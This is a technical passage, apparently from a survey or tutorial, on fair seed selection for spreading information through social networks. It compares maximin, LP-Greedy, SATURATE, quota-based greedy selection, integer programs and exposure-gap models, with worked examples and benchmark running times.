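This obstacle disappears when there are at least as many seeds as groups, because the campaign can then seed the best person for each group. By submodularity, k seeds can give a group at most k times the coverage that its best single seed gives. Under this rule, every group's coverage is therefore at least 1/k of the highest minimum coverage that k seeds can achieve, which is a weak guarantee.

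A campaign should therefore count its groups before it adopts maximin. A check for disparity should combine attributes, which quickly multiplies the groups. Two sexes, five ethnicities and three age bands make 30 groups. If the campaign has 15 seeds and no choice of them can reach all 30 groups, maximin rates every choice the same. The campaign would then have to merge groups, find more seeds or use the welfare objective with a positive exponent, which still rewards reaching 29 groups more than reaching 20.

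### The lowest chance of any single person

Fish and colleagues apply maximin to individuals, which amounts to treating each person as a group of one. They reach this choice by comparing a family of measures called generalized means. If p_v is the chance that person v hears the information, the mean with parameter φ is

M_φ = [(1/n) · Σ p_v^φ]^(1/φ),

where the sum runs over all n people. At φ = 1 this is the average chance, or total spread divided by n. As φ falls, low chances count for more, and in the limit of minus infinity only the lowest chance counts. These means rank seed sets as the welfare objective does, with φ in the place of a, but they apply to people instead of groups.

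Fish and colleagues first asked whether any measure in this family would stop new seeds from widening the gap between the better-off and the worse-off, and found that none does. In their example with four people, person 1 is already a seed and has a one-way tie to person 2, who has one-way ties to persons 3 and 4. Person 2 is the best new seed whichever mean the campaign uses. At p = 0.1, adding person 2 raises the average chance of being informed from 55% to 100% for persons 1 and 2, and from 1% to 10% for persons 3 and 4. The gap grows from 54 to 90 points, although nobody's chance falls.

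They therefore propose a weaker requirement called balance. It rules out some outcomes in which the best choice of seeds helps the better-off part of the network and does nothing for the worse-off part. Such an outcome violates balance only if other seeds would have helped the worse-off part, but even the most helpful ones would not have lifted it above the better-off part's starting level.

The average fails this test. Suppose eight people with no ties are split into two groups of four, and the first group already has two seeds. Two more seeds will inform two more people wherever they go, so average coverage will be 50% whether both go to the first group, leaving coverage at 100% and 0%, or both go to the second, bringing each group to 50%. Fish and colleagues show that every generalized mean except the minimum can fail in a similar way.

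The minimum passes because additional seeds never reduce anyone's chance. Suppose the person with the lowest chance is in the worse-off part, and some choice of seeds would raise the lowest chance there. That choice would also raise the lowest chance in the whole network, so the best choice must raise it too, which it can do only by helping the worse-off part.

This argument favours the minimum only when the campaign has enough seeds to raise the lowest chance. Among the eight people without connections, two more seeds can't raise it above zero. Every choice of seeds therefore gives the same minimum, so individual maximin would also accept the split of 100% and 0%.

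Individual maximin is also hard to approximate, even if everyone can be reached. Fish and colleagues prove this with another encoding of set cover. They add one person with one-way ties to everyone who stands for a set. Nobody can inform this extra person, so they must be a seed, and k seeds remain. If k sets cover all the elements, seeding the people who stand for those sets gives everyone a chance of at least p. If no k sets do, someone is two steps from the nearest seed. Set cover is still NP-hard when every element belongs to at most two sets, and that person's chance is then at most 1 − (1 − p²)². At p = 0.1 this is 2% instead of 10%, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best lowest chance. At p = 0.5 it is 44% instead of 50%, which rules out only guarantees above 87.5%. The proof fails when p is above about 0.62.

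Greedy selection can do far worse than these limits require. Take seven people in a line, with p = 0.5 and two seeds. Greedy selection starts with the person in the middle, which gives the two people at the ends a chance of 12.5% each. A second seed can help only one end, so the lowest chance stays at 12.5%. Seeding the second and sixth people instead would raise it to 44%. Fish and colleagues prove that the lowest chance under greedy selection shrinks exponentially, relative to the best achievable, as the line gets longer. With 60 people, it is at most about a thousandth of the best achievable.

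They tested several simple rules on six real networks of 803 to 8,638 people, with up to 100 seeds and values of p from 0.1 to 0.5. Myopic seeds the person with the lowest current chance of being informed, recalculates everyone's chances and repeats. Naïve Myopic calculates the chances once, after a well-connected first seed, and then seeds the people with the lowest chances. Both can fail badly in principle. For example, if two people are at remote dead ends, Myopic seeds one of them and leaves the other's chance unchanged, even though seeding someone between them could have helped both.

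In the experiments, however, the lowest chance of being informed was higher under these two rules than under any other method, including an algorithm that maximizes total spread. Greedy selection did fairly well on the smaller networks but was too slow for the larger ones. Choosing 100 seeds among 1,294 people took 23 minutes with greedy selection, 17 seconds with Myopic and 0.2 seconds with Naïve Myopic. Myopic also made people's chances depend less on how many contacts they had and how close they were to the centre of the network.

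Myopic even had a higher total spread than the algorithm designed to maximize total spread. Fish and colleagues suggest that each seed Myopic adds is sure to increase the total, while an algorithm that aims for total spread may place seeds where people would have heard anyway. They show results only for p of 0.3 or more but report similar behaviour at lower values. The tests used only the largest connected part of each network, so they do not show how the rules perform when there are more isolated people than seeds.

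### Setting a target and searching for the highest one

Better methods are available when a campaign has only a few groups and many more seeds than groups. Most of them check whether k seeds can give every group coverage of at least W, which is easier than maximizing the lowest coverage directly. They then use binary search, also called bisection, to find the highest W that k seeds can achieve.

The simplest version is an algorithm called SATURATE, by Krause and colleagues. For a given W, it caps each group's coverage at W and adds up the capped values:

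Σ min{u_C(S), W}.

A cap is an increasing concave function, so this sum is monotone and submodular. It reaches its maximum, W times the number of groups, exactly when every group has coverage of at least W. Greedy selection adds seeds until that happens. If it needs more seeds than the budget allows, the algorithm tries a lower W, and otherwise a higher one.

With W = 1/3 in the example network, A1 adds 1/3 to the sum. A2 then adds nothing because group A has reached its cap, but B1 adds another 1/3, which completes the sum. Two seeds are not enough for any higher target, so the search returns 1/3. In the network of two groups of 100, a target of 50% selects the two hubs, because each adds 50 points to the sum and a cross-group pair adds only two points.

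SATURATE is guaranteed to match the highest minimum coverage that k seeds can achieve, but only if it may use more than k seeds. The number of seeds it may need, as a multiple of k, grows with the logarithm of the most coverage one person can add, summed over all groups. Krause and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm is likely to achieve the same guarantee with substantially fewer. Campaigns usually can't exceed their budget. They can still run SATURATE with exactly k seeds, but the guarantee no longer applies. Krause and colleagues ran it this way in their experiments on placing sensors, and it worked well.

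Chekuri, Vondrák and Zenklusen showed in 2010 how to keep to the budget and still get nearly 63% of the target for every group, provided that there are few groups. Later algorithms follow the same plan:

1. Immediately seed anyone who alone would provide more than a small, fixed part of some group's target.
2. Give every other person a probability of being a seed, so that the probabilities add up to the number of seeds left. Start with all of them at zero and raise them in small steps. In each step, favour people who bring every group closer to its target.
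3. Turn the probabilities into an actual seed set of the right size, with a random procedure called swap rounding.
4. Repeat with other targets, using binary search.

The probabilities help because they let a campaign split a seed between two groups, when a whole seed may have to go to one. Each small step closes the same fraction of the remaining gap for every group, so the factor of 1 − 1/e arises as it does in ordinary greedy selection. Step 1 comes first because swap rounding keeps every group's coverage close to its expected value only if no single person contributes too much to any group's coverage.

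The original version was impractical because its running time grows with the eighth power of the number of people. For a network of 65, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations. Udwani (2017) proposed a much faster version in *Multi-objective Maximization of Monotone Submodular Functions with Cardinality Constraint*. It runs ordinary greedy selection on a weighted sum of the groups' coverage, raises the weights of poorly covered groups, and repeats. But its guarantee is multiplied by another factor of 1 − 1/e, which reduces it to about 40%.

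Tsang and colleagues brought the guarantee back to nearly 63% by carrying out step 2 differently. They treat each small step as a game between two players. One chooses which people's probabilities to raise, and the other puts weight on the groups making the least progress relative to what they still need. Averaged over many rounds, the first player's choices help all the groups at once. The overall method is a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which solves an optimization problem by repeatedly moving a short way in the best available direction.

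If some k seeds can give every group coverage W, their algorithm gives each group, with high probability, at least about

(1 − ε) · (1 − m / (k ε³)) · (1 − 1/e) · W − ε,

where m is the number of groups and ε is a precision that the user chooses. As k grows with m fixed, this approaches 63% of W. For small budgets it is useless. With two groups and ε = 0.1, m/ε³ is 2,000, so the formula gives nothing positive until the campaign has more than 2,000 seeds. With two groups and 15 seeds, the budget in the tests on homeless young people, it is negative for every ε between 0 and 1.

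The case for using the algorithm in such a campaign therefore rests on those tests, where it gave the worst-off group higher coverage than plain greedy selection did. For groups based on birth sex, the version for diversity constraints did slightly better than the algorithm, but the difference was within the margin of error.

### Drawing each seed from a calculated lottery

*An Asymptotically Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Multiobjective Submodular Maximization at Scale* (Spaeh and Miyauchi, 2025) presents LP-Greedy, which adds one whole person at a time, as greedy selection does, and uses neither fractional seeds nor binary search. Often no single person helps every group, so in each round the algorithm calculates probabilities for choosing each person such that the choice helps every group on average, then draws the next seed at random using those probabilities.

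Let S be the seeds so far, x_v the probability of drawing person v, and g_C(v) the amount that v would add to the coverage of group C. The algorithm chooses the probabilities that make ξ as large as possible while

Σ x_v · [k · g_C(v) + u_C(S)] ≥ ξ for every group C,

where the sum runs over all people. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The expression in brackets is the coverage that group C would have if k more seeds each added as much as v does.

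OPT is the highest coverage that any k seeds can achieve for the worst-off group. A good lottery for the next seed always exists, because choosing uniformly at random from the best set of k seeds raises each group's coverage, on average, by at least 1/k of the gap between its current coverage and OPT. The ordinary greedy guarantee rests on the same step. Each group's coverage, averaged over the draws, is therefore at least 63% of OPT for any budget k.

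In the first round of the example, the best lottery is between the best person for each group. A1 gives group A coverage of 1/3, and B1 gives group B coverage of 1/2. The two groups gain equally on average when the chance of drawing A1 divided by 3 equals the chance of drawing B1 divided by 2, so the algorithm draws A1 with probability 0.6 and B1 with probability 0.4.

| First seed | Lottery for the second seed | Lowest coverage at the end |
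|---|---|---|
| A1 (60%) | B1 with probability 5/9, A2 with probability 4/9 | 1/3 with B1, 0 with A2 |
| B1 (40%) | A1 with probability 6/7, B2 with probability 1/7 | 1/3 with A1, 0 with B2 |

A run finds the best pair, A1 and B1, with probability 0.6 × 5/9 + 0.4 × 6/7, or about 68%. Otherwise it leaves one group with nothing, so the algorithm runs several times and keeps the seed set that gives the worst-off group the highest coverage. After four runs, the chance of having found the best pair is about 99%. Averaged over the draws of a single run, each group has coverage of 38%. No fixed pair can give both groups that much, which is the attraction of choosing seeds by lottery.

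Spaeh and Miyauchi found that, in practice, the lottery gives too high a chance to people who help a group that is already ahead. In their experiments, they multiplied the current coverage u_C(S) by 10 in the linear program, which concentrates the draws on the group that is behind. In the example network, any multiplier of 3 or more makes the second draw certain, so every run ends with A1 and B1. However, the algorithm's proof does not cover the version with the multiplier.

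The proof doesn't cover most campaigns because it requires a budget of at least 108 · (m/ε³) · ln m to guarantee every group at least 1 − 1/e − ε of OPT in the same run. For two groups and ε = 0.1, that is about 150,000 seeds. Even ε = 0.6, which guarantees only 3% of OPT, requires nearly 700.

For a particular network, the linear program gives a more useful result, an upper bound on OPT. Without the multiplier, its optimal value ξ is never below OPT, because a lottery that always picks the best seed set satisfies the conditions with ξ = OPT. In the first round of the example, ξ is 0.4, so no pair of seeds can give both groups more than 40%. This shows, without trying all 120 pairs, that the 33% reached by A1 and B1 is at least five sixths of the best possible. On a real network, the bound is only as accurate as the coverage estimates used to compute it.

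Spaeh and Miyauchi tested LP-Greedy with 20 runs on the synthetic Antelope Valley networks of 500 people. When people were grouped by ethnicity, into five groups, LP-Greedy gave the worst-off group higher coverage than the algorithm of Tsang and colleagues and several simpler rules did, especially with large budgets. When people were grouped by another attribute and the budget was small, SATURATE did better.

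### One list of seeds for each group

The two-step method of Rui and colleagues relies on the coverage of a single group being submodular. The first step uses ordinary greedy selection to make a separate list of k seeds for each group, each time adding the person who most raises that group's coverage. In the example network, group A's list is A1 and A2, and group B's is B1 and B2. The second step, which has two variants, combines the lists into one seed set.

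The uniform variant takes the first person on every list, then the second person on every list, and so on, skipping anyone who is already a seed. If the remaining budget is too small for a full round, it picks from that round whoever most raises the lowest coverage. At each step, the greedy variant compares the next available person on each list and adds the one who most raises the lowest coverage. With two seeds in the example network, both variants choose A1 and B1. The greedy variant still begins with a tie at zero, but only between A1 and B1, because A2 and B2 are not at the top of a list. Whichever of A1 and B1 it adds first, it adds the other next.

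The uniform variant has a guarantee for any network. It uses at least the first k/m people from each list, rounded down. When k is a multiple of m, this is at least 1/m of each list, and because returns diminish along a list, it provides at least 1/m of the whole list's coverage. Every group therefore gets at least (1/m) · (1 − 1/e − ε) of the highest achievable minimum coverage, or about 32% with two groups and 21% with three.

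The true guarantee for this equal division of the budget, which Udwani considers as a simple heuristic, is slightly better. With m groups, the greedy bound for part of a budget gives 1 − e^(−1/m), or 39% for two groups and 28% for three, apart from the error in the estimates. This bound holds for budgets as small as two seeds, unlike the formulas for LP-Greedy and the algorithm of Tsang and colleagues.

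For the greedy variant, Rui and colleagues state a guarantee of 1 − 1/e − ε when no ties connect the groups. It holds for two groups but needs a correction for three or more. Suppose B2 in the example network forms a third group, C, on its own instead of belonging to B. With three seeds, the best choice is A1, B1 and B2, which gives a lowest coverage of 1/3. The greedy variant first compares A1, B1 and B2, and each leaves the lowest coverage at zero because at least one group is still unreached. If it settles equal scores by highest total spread, it takes A1. In the next round A2, B1 and B2 all score zero for the same reason, and it takes A2 by the same rule. The third seed can't reach both B and C, so the lowest coverage ends at zero.

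Rui and colleagues require more seeds than groups, but that doesn't remove the problem. With four seeds to choose, a program that stores group A first and breaks ties by taking the first candidate would take all four from group A's list. The proof assumes that each seed goes to the group with the lowest coverage at the time. Ties at zero break this assumption, because adding a seed to the wrong group then looks no worse than adding it to the right one.

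Breaking ties in favour of a group with the lowest current coverage fixes the problem, and the proof then works for disconnected groups. If the worst-off group ends with fewer seeds than in the best solution, some other group must have more. Just before that other group received its last seed, it had the lowest coverage but already had at least as many seeds as in the best solution. Its coverage was therefore at least 1 − 1/e − ε times the lowest coverage in the best solution. The worst-off group had at least as much coverage at that moment, and adding seeds can't reduce it. Anyone who uses the greedy variant with three or more groups should check how the software breaks ties.

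Both variants can miss people who inform several groups at once. Suppose there are two groups and two seeds to choose. Each group has a hub who informs 30% of it and nobody else, while two other people each inform 29% of both groups, with no overlap. The hubs head the lists, so both variants select them, and the lowest coverage is 30%. Selecting the other two people would have raised it to 58%. LP-Greedy would find them in the first run, because no mixture of the hubs adds as much to both groups on average as either of these people does.

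### Results and running times on seven networks

Rui and colleagues compared their variants with LP-Greedy, with greedy selection that directly maximizes the lowest group coverage, and with a standard method for maximizing total spread. The seven networks had 500 to nearly 200,000 nodes and two or three groups each. Two of them consist of enzymes and proteins, so they are useful for testing speed and unequal group sizes but not for judging what happens in a community. In each network, between 11% and 50% of ties connected different groups, so none met the condition for the greedy variant's guarantee.

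The greedy variant, LP-Greedy, still achieved the highest or nearly the highest coverage of the worst-off group throughout. On the Antelope Valley network, grouped by gender, it came second, the uniform variant came third, and ordinary greedy selection for the lowest group coverage came last. LP-Greedy did much better than the method for total spread on the enzyme and protein networks, where the smallest group made up 2% or 3% of the network. When the groups were of similar size, as with gender on Facebook or age on the streaming site Twitch, all the methods performed about equally well, except for the uniform variant in some cases.

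The uniform variant did worst on two university Facebook networks of students and staff, where staff made up only 10–12% of the members. It did worse there than even the method that ignores groups, probably because it gives both groups the same number of seeds. Half the seeds are then chosen to reach staff, whom the information would have reached anyway through the dense network, and fewer are left for students.

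The table gives the time each method took to choose 50 seeds.

| Network and groups | People | Greedy on the lowest coverage | LP-Greedy | Uniform variant | Greedy variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antelope Valley, gender | 500 | 4 s | 71 min | 0.5 s | 1.3 s |
| Enzymes, category | 19,600 | 5 min | 29 min | 29 s | 79 s |
| Proteins, category | 43,500 | 10 min | 39 min | 44 s | 114 s |
| Vermont Facebook, role | 7,300 | 17 min | no result | 69 s | 75 s |
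| Santa Cruz Facebook, role | 8,900 | 21 min | no result | 69 s | 74 s |
| Gowalla, use of check-ins | 196,600 | 49 min | 28 hours for 10 seeds | 157 s | 172 s |
| Twitch, age | 168,100 | 14 hours | no result | 44 min | 45 min |

On the Facebook networks, LP-Greedy had not finished after three days, even with a budget of 10. Making the lists takes most of the time in the two-step method, and a campaign can reuse them to compare the two variants.

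LP-Greedy's figures may partly reflect how Rui and colleagues ran it. Spaeh and Miyauchi excluded a competing method from their tests on Antelope Valley networks because it took more than ten minutes per run, which suggests that LP-Greedy took much less than 71 minutes on their laptop. For a community of a few hundred people, any of these methods is fast enough.

Such a campaign can run the greedy variant, LP-Greedy and SATURATE, simulate new cascades from each resulting seed set, and keep the set whose worst-off group has the highest coverage. It can break ties by choosing the set with the highest total spread. The value of ξ from the first round of LP-Greedy limits how much better any other seed set could be. If the best seeds reach 20% of the worst-off group and ξ is 22%, further searching is hardly worthwhile. If ξ is 50%, the bound may be loose, but the campaign has reason to try other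 methods before accepting 20%.

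## Setting seed quotas and equalising coverage

Maximin and the welfare objective assign a score to every seed set, and the campaign chooses the set with the highest score. Seed quotas and limits on the coverage gap between groups instead exclude some seed sets, and the campaign chooses the remaining set with the highest total spread. Greedy selection works well with quotas, but not with a limit on the gap.

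### Greedy selection within each group's allowance

If every group has a fixed number of seeds, greedy selection needs only one change. In each round it considers only people whose group has seeds left. With four seeds in the example network, three for group A and one for group B, it first picks A1, A2 and B1. B2 would add one more person, but group B has no seeds left, so the last seed goes to one of the hubs' contacts in group A, which adds half a person.

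Some quotas set both a minimum and a maximum number of seeds for each group. The algorithm then has to keep places free for groups still below their minimum. Each group takes up as many places as the larger of its minimum and its current number of seeds. A candidate is allowed only if, after the addition, these places add up to at most k and no group exceeds its maximum. If k is 2 and each group has a minimum of one, A2 is not allowed after A1, because two seeds for group A and one place reserved for group B make three.

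This procedure reaches at least half of the best total spread that the quotas allow. *Happiness Maximizing Sets under Group Fairness Constraints* (2022), which is about choosing a few records from a database, uses the same guarantee. For fixed quotas, the greedy set S and the best set O contain equally many people from each group, so we can pair each greedy pick with a partner in O from the same group. The partner was also allowed when the algorithm made that pick, so the pick added at least as much as the partner would have. By submodularity, the partner would add no more to the finished set S than it would have added then. Adding all of O to S therefore gains at most σ(S), the sum of the greedy gains. Since S and O together inform at least as many people as O alone, σ(O) is at most 2σ(S).

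Greedy selection can do almost this badly. Suppose a campaign needs one seed from each of two groups, and information passes along each tie in only one direction and always gets through. Ann, in group A, informs Bea, the only person in group B with any ties, and Bea informs 49 others in group A. Carl, also in group A, informs a different 49. Greedy selection takes Ann, who reaches 51 people including herself. The seed from group B can then add only one more, for a total of 52, whereas Bea and Carl would have reached 100.

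Better algorithms restore the usual guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value. Mahabadi, Sarkar and Tarnawski (2026), in *Improved Algorithms for Fair Matroid Submodular Maximization*, explain that a budget and quotas for non-overlapping groups together reduce to a single matroid constraint. In a matroid, every subset of an allowed set is also allowed, and a smaller allowed set can always be extended with some member of a larger one. Under such constraints, algorithms reach the 63% guarantee by raising each person's probability of being a seed in small steps and then rounding the probabilities to choose the seeds, as some maximin methods do. Quotas therefore don't weaken the guarantee, but it compares the result with the best seed set that meets them, so it doesn't limit how much the quotas themselves can reduce the spread.

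Quotas are much harder to meet when groups overlap. Mahabadi and colleagues cite a proof that when people can belong to three or more groups, even checking whether any selection meets all the quotas is NP-hard. This applies to a campaign with separate quotas for gender, ethnicity and age. The campaign could instead set quotas for combinations of the three, which don't overlap, but many combinations would be entitled to less than one seed. It could also accept quotas that hold only on average over a random choice of seeds, for which an algorithm achieves nearly the full 63%.

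Other restrictions on the seeds cause similar problems. For example, a programme for homeless young people might be limited to one seed from each hostel but also have to give every group a minimum number. One earlier algorithm guaranteed each group only half its minimum, rounded down, so a group due one seed could get none. The algorithm of Mahabadi and colleagues gives each group, on average, at least 1 − ε of its minimum, and reaches at least 0.499ε of the best possible value (here, the spread of information). Setting ε to 0.5 guarantees half of each minimum and about a quarter of the best spread, while lowering it to 0.1 raises the share of each minimum to 90% but cuts the guaranteed spread to about 5% of the best. The algorithm starts from a high-value selection and randomly applies some of the exchanges that would bring it closer to the quotas, so no group is certain to lose out. In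 experiments on clustering, recommendation and coverage, its selections were nearly as valuable as those of a method that ignored the minimums, so the 5% guarantee is very pessimistic.

A campaign may also want to meet seed quotas while keeping the lowest group coverage high. SATURATE's capped sum is submodular, so greedy selection within the quotas achieves at least half of the best possible sum. With two groups, however, one could reach its cap while the other got nothing. *Happiness Maximizing Sets under Group Fairness Constraints* solves the same problem by repeating the greedy selection several times and combining the results, which multiplies the budget and every quota by the number of repetitions.

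### Why a limit on the coverage gap is harder

Removing a seed from a set that keeps the gap small can make the gap too large, so the constraint is not a matroid. In the example network, the gap is 17 percentage points with A1 and B1 together, 33 with A1 alone and 50 with B1 alone.

Greedy selection that respects the limit at every step can therefore pick seeds with a much smaller total spread than another pair would have. With a limit of 20 points, the only people it can pick first are A2's contacts, each of whom reaches 19% of group A. B2 is then the only second pick that stays within the limit. These two seeds have a total spread of 3.25, compared with 6 for A1 and B1.

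With two groups, a simple alternative is to try every division of the budget between them. For each division, the campaign runs greedy selection within those quotas, measures the gap, and keeps the allowed seed set with the highest total spread. In the example network this means three runs:

| Seeds for A and B | Greedy choice | Total spread | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | A1 and A2 | 7 | 58 points |
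| 1 and 1 | A1 and B1 | 6 | 17 points |
| 0 and 2 | B1 and B2 | 3 | 75 points |

This finds the right pair for a limit of 20 points. For a limit of 15 it finds no pair, although A1 and one of B1's contacts would meet that limit. The division of seeds was right, but the search tried only the person with the highest spread in each group.

### Writing the rule into an integer program

Farnadi and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it with standard software. They therefore don't need to design a new algorithm for each fairness rule.

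The program starts from m live-edge graphs, drawn by tossing all the coins m times. For each person i, the variable yᵢ is 1 if they are a seed and 0 otherwise. For each person i and sample q, the variable x_iq is 1 if i hears the information in that sample. If R_q(i) is the set of people who could inform i in sample q, including i, the basic program is

maximize Σ x_iq, with x_iq ≤ Σ yⱼ over all j in R_q(i), and Σ yᵢ ≤ k.

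Under the first condition, a person counts as informed only if a seed can reach them. Each fairness rule takes only a few more lines. Here, a group's coverage is the average of x_iq over its members and all samples.

| Rule | Change to the program |
|---|---|
| Proportional seed quota | The sum of yᵢ over each group C must be within ε of k · \|C\|/n |
| Coverage parity within a tolerance | For every two groups, the difference in coverage must be at most δ |
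| Maximin | Maximize a new variable t, which no group's coverage may fall below |
| Diversity constraints | Each group's coverage must be at least what it could achieve alone |

For parity, Farnadi and colleagues use a slightly different condition, comparing each group's share of the informed people with its share of the population.

Parity also needs an extra constraint, because the basic program never forces x_iq to be 1 when a person is informed. With a limit of 15 points in the example network, the program could choose A1 and B1 and undercount the informed people in group B just enough for the gap to appear to be 15 points. Its total would be about 5.9, more than the 5.75 of the best pair that really meets the limit. Requiring x_iq to be at least yⱼ for every j in R_q(i) prevents this. Maximin doesn't need the constraint, since undercounting can only lower t.

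Farnadi and colleagues tested the programs on the 20 synthetic Antelope Valley networks, choosing 25 seeds. They allowed two hours per problem on machines with 40 processors. Using fewer than 100 samples produced much worse seeds. With 1,000 samples, the seeds matched the best conventional method for total spread but took far longer to find, so they used 100 for the fair versions.

Maximin and parity gave the worst-covered group the most coverage. Proportional quotas helped it only a little compared with ignoring the groups, and diversity constraints left it worse off when people were grouped by age or ethnicity. The maximin program covered the worst-off group about as well as Tsang and colleagues' algorithm or better, and its advantage was clearest when people were grouped by gender. For diversity constraints, the integer program reached more people in total than their algorithm and violated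 the constraints less.

The program's solution still broke the limits sometimes, because it is optimal only for the 100 samples the program uses. A campaign may therefore need to set slightly tighter limits in the program than the ones it wants to meet.

Size is the main limitation. With 100 samples, 500 people already require 50,000 variables for who hears, and 10,000 people would require a million. Becker and colleagues consider the framework unlikely to work on large networks. The sets R_q(i) are reverse-reachable sets, so a program could include a fixed number of random targets from each group instead of everyone in every sample. The number of these variables would then no longer grow with the population, though the software would still have to search among all possible seeds. For a community of a few hundred people, the programs are a good choice, especially when quotas overlap or organisers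 want to combine a quota with a limit on the gap.

### Separate thresholds for a minority

All these methods need the full network. A campaign that knows little more than how many contacts each person has can instead seed everyone whose number of contacts is above a threshold. *Seeding Network Influence in Biased Networks and the Benefits of Diversity* (Stoica, Han and Chaintreau, 2020) studies what happens when that threshold differs between groups, comparing three rules with the same budget. Agnostic seeding uses one threshold for everyone. Parity seeding sets a threshold for each group so that its share of the seeds matches its share of the population. Diversity seeding also favours the minority, but doesn't require exact proportions.

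Their network model grows by adding people one at a time. Newcomers tend to connect to people with many ties, and a tie between the majority and the minority forms only with a certain probability. In *Inequality in graph algorithms*, a set of slides on this work, Stoica (2020) explains that the number of contacts follows a power law in each group, with an exponent above 3 for the minority and below 3 for the majority. A higher exponent means fewer people with very many contacts. If the exponents were 3.5 and 2.8, for example, doubling the threshold would divide the number of eligible minority members by 5.7 and the number of eligible majority members by only 3.5. A high common threshold therefore selects almost nobody from the minority.

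Lowering the minority's threshold replaces some majority seeds with minority members who have fewer contacts, but more of those contacts may be people whom no other seed would reach. Suppose the last majority seed has 20 contacts and other seeds would inform 60% of them, which leaves 8. A minority member with 12 contacts, of whom other seeds would inform 20%, has 9.6 left and is the better choice. In a small campaign, this exchange reduces the number of people informed, because the majority seeds are all major hubs whose contacts overlap little. It can increase the number in a large campaign, where the last majority seeds have fewer contacts and more overlap with other seeds' contacts.

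Diversity therefore increases reach only above a minimum number of seeds. Stoica gives figures for a simulated network of about 53,000 people, 18.6% of them in the minority. Above 9,118 seeds, diversity seeding reaches more people than agnostic seeding. Above 11,286, parity seeding also reaches more people than agnostic seeding, but still fewer than diversity seeding. As the groups become more equal in size, diversity seeding needs fewer seeds to overtake agnostic seeding, but parity seeding does not follow the same pattern.

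These campaigns are very large, seeding 17% and 21% of the population. A campaign that can seed only 1% would reach fewer people in this network if it used either rule. In co-authorship data from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, Stoica and colleagues found that their condition was often met, so not every network requires as many seeds as the simulated one.

The gain in reach is also measured against a simple rule that picks the people with the most contacts. A quota can't raise the highest possible total spread, because it only rules out some seed sets. It helps here because ranking people by number of contacts ignores overlap in whom they reach, and favouring the minority happens to correct some of that error. Greedy selection already accounts for overlap, so it has less to gain from a quota.

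### Equal shares of seeds and unequal outcomes

Matching each group's share of the seeds to its share of the population still doesn't make the groups' outcomes equal. In *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization*, Du, Meng and colleagues (2026) calculate the remaining gap and search for seeds that close it.

Most of their results use an additive exposure model instead of a cascade. Being a seed adds β to a person's score, and each contact who is a seed adds γ. Someone with five seeded contacts therefore gets 5γ from them, although in a cascade a person can hear the news for the first time only once. The scores are not probabilities and can exceed 1. This simplification makes the effects of seeds add up exactly, so choosing the people with the most contacts as seeds gives the highest total score.

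In their six-person example, one group is a triangle, the other is a connected pair and an isolated person, and β and γ are both 1. Each seed in the triangle adds 3 points to its own group, while a seed in the other group adds at most 2, so equal numbers of seeds always give the triangle's group more points.

The general result concerns random networks. Two members of group A have a tie with probability r_A, two members of group B with probability r_B, and members of different groups with probability q. Suppose the campaign seeds a share π_A of group A and π_B of group B without looking at the ties. The sizes of the groups are n_A and n_B. A member of group A then has on average (n_A − 1)r_A π_A seeded contacts in their own group and n_B q π_B in the other, so the expected average score is

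in group A: βπ_A + γ[(n_A − 1)r_A π_A + n_B q π_B],

in group B: βπ_B + γ[(n_B − 1)r_B π_B + n_A q π_A].

Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms gives

expected gap = κ₁(π_A − π_B) + κ₂π_B,

where κ₁ = β + γ[(n_A − 1)r_A − n_A q] and κ₂ = γ[(n_A − 1)r_A − (n_B − 1)r_B + (n_B − n_A)q].

The first term is the allocation part, which is zero when both groups have the same share of seeds. The second is the structural part. When the groups are the same size, it is proportional to r_A − r_B, so it remains whenever one group has denser ties than the other.

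One of their simulated settings has 500 people in each group, r_A = 6%, r_B = 2%, q = 0.5%, β = 1 and γ = 0.3, and 100 of the 1,000 people are seeds. If each group has 50 seeds, the expected average score is 1.07 in group A and 0.47 in group B. This gap of 0.60 is entirely structural. Closing it takes about 26 seeds in group A and 74 in group B, which brings both averages to 0.63. Group B's average rises by 0.16 and group A's falls by 0.44, so the total score falls by 19%.

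### The lower limit on the gap

A campaign may not want one group to have nearly three times as many seeds as the other. Suppose the shares may differ by at most τ. With groups of equal size and an overall share of seeds π, the expected gap becomes κ₂π + c(π_A − π_B), where c = κ₁ − κ₂/2. If A is the group with denser ties, the smallest size this gap can have is

κ₂π − |c|τ, or zero if that is negative.

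The limit falls linearly as the tolerance grows, provided the available seeds allow the shares to differ by that much. In the setting above, it is 0.60 at τ = 0, 0.29 at 5 percentage points and zero at 9.6 points. The average gap in the simulations followed the limit closely, falling from 0.586 with no tolerance to 0.291 at 5 points. Beyond 9.6 points, the gap levelled off at about 0.03 because individual random networks still differ from the average.

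The sign of c determines which group needs more seeds. Normally c is positive, and the group with fewer ties needs more. If ties between the groups are dense enough, a seed helps the other group more than its own, so c is negative and the campaign should put more seeds in the well-connected group to help the poorly connected one. If c is zero, moving seeds between the groups does not change the expected gap.

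The structural part also depends on how people benefit from their contacts. Du and colleagues repeated the calculation with a benefit that depends on the share of a person's contacts who are seeds, not their number. With equal access, everyone who has contacts then expects the same benefit, and only isolated people cause a structural gap. In the simulations this gap was about 0.001, however unequal the density of ties. The same network and seeds can therefore look very unfair in one model and almost perfectly fair in the other, so the campaign has to decide which model better matches how people benefit from its information.

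### Swapping seeds within a quota

The lower limit applies only when the campaign ignores the ties. In a known network it can choose particular people, and two people with equally many contacts can affect the gap differently. Someone in group B whose contacts are mostly in group A does little to help group B catch up. Du and colleagues give each person v a total contribution, β + γ times their number of contacts, and a contribution to the gap,

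w_v = (what v adds to group A's average) − (what v adds to group B's average).

The gap for any seed set is the absolute value of the sum of its members' w_v. Their method, Decoupled Procedural Allocation (DPA), searches for seeds as follows:

1. List the divisions of the budget that keep the difference in access within the tolerance.
2. For each division, add up the lowest possible values of w_v in each group, then the highest. If the range between the two sums misses the gap the campaign will accept, no seeds with this division can work.
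3. In each group, rank people by their total contribution minus ν · w_v and take the top ones. At ν = 0 these are the people with the most contacts. Raising ν gives up some total outcome to reduce group A's lead, and bisection finds the value at which the gap becomes acceptable. If group B leads, use −w_v instead.
4. Swap seeds with other members of the same group when that brings the gap within the limit or raises the total.
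5. Return the acceptable seed set with the highest total. If there is none, return the one with the smallest gap.

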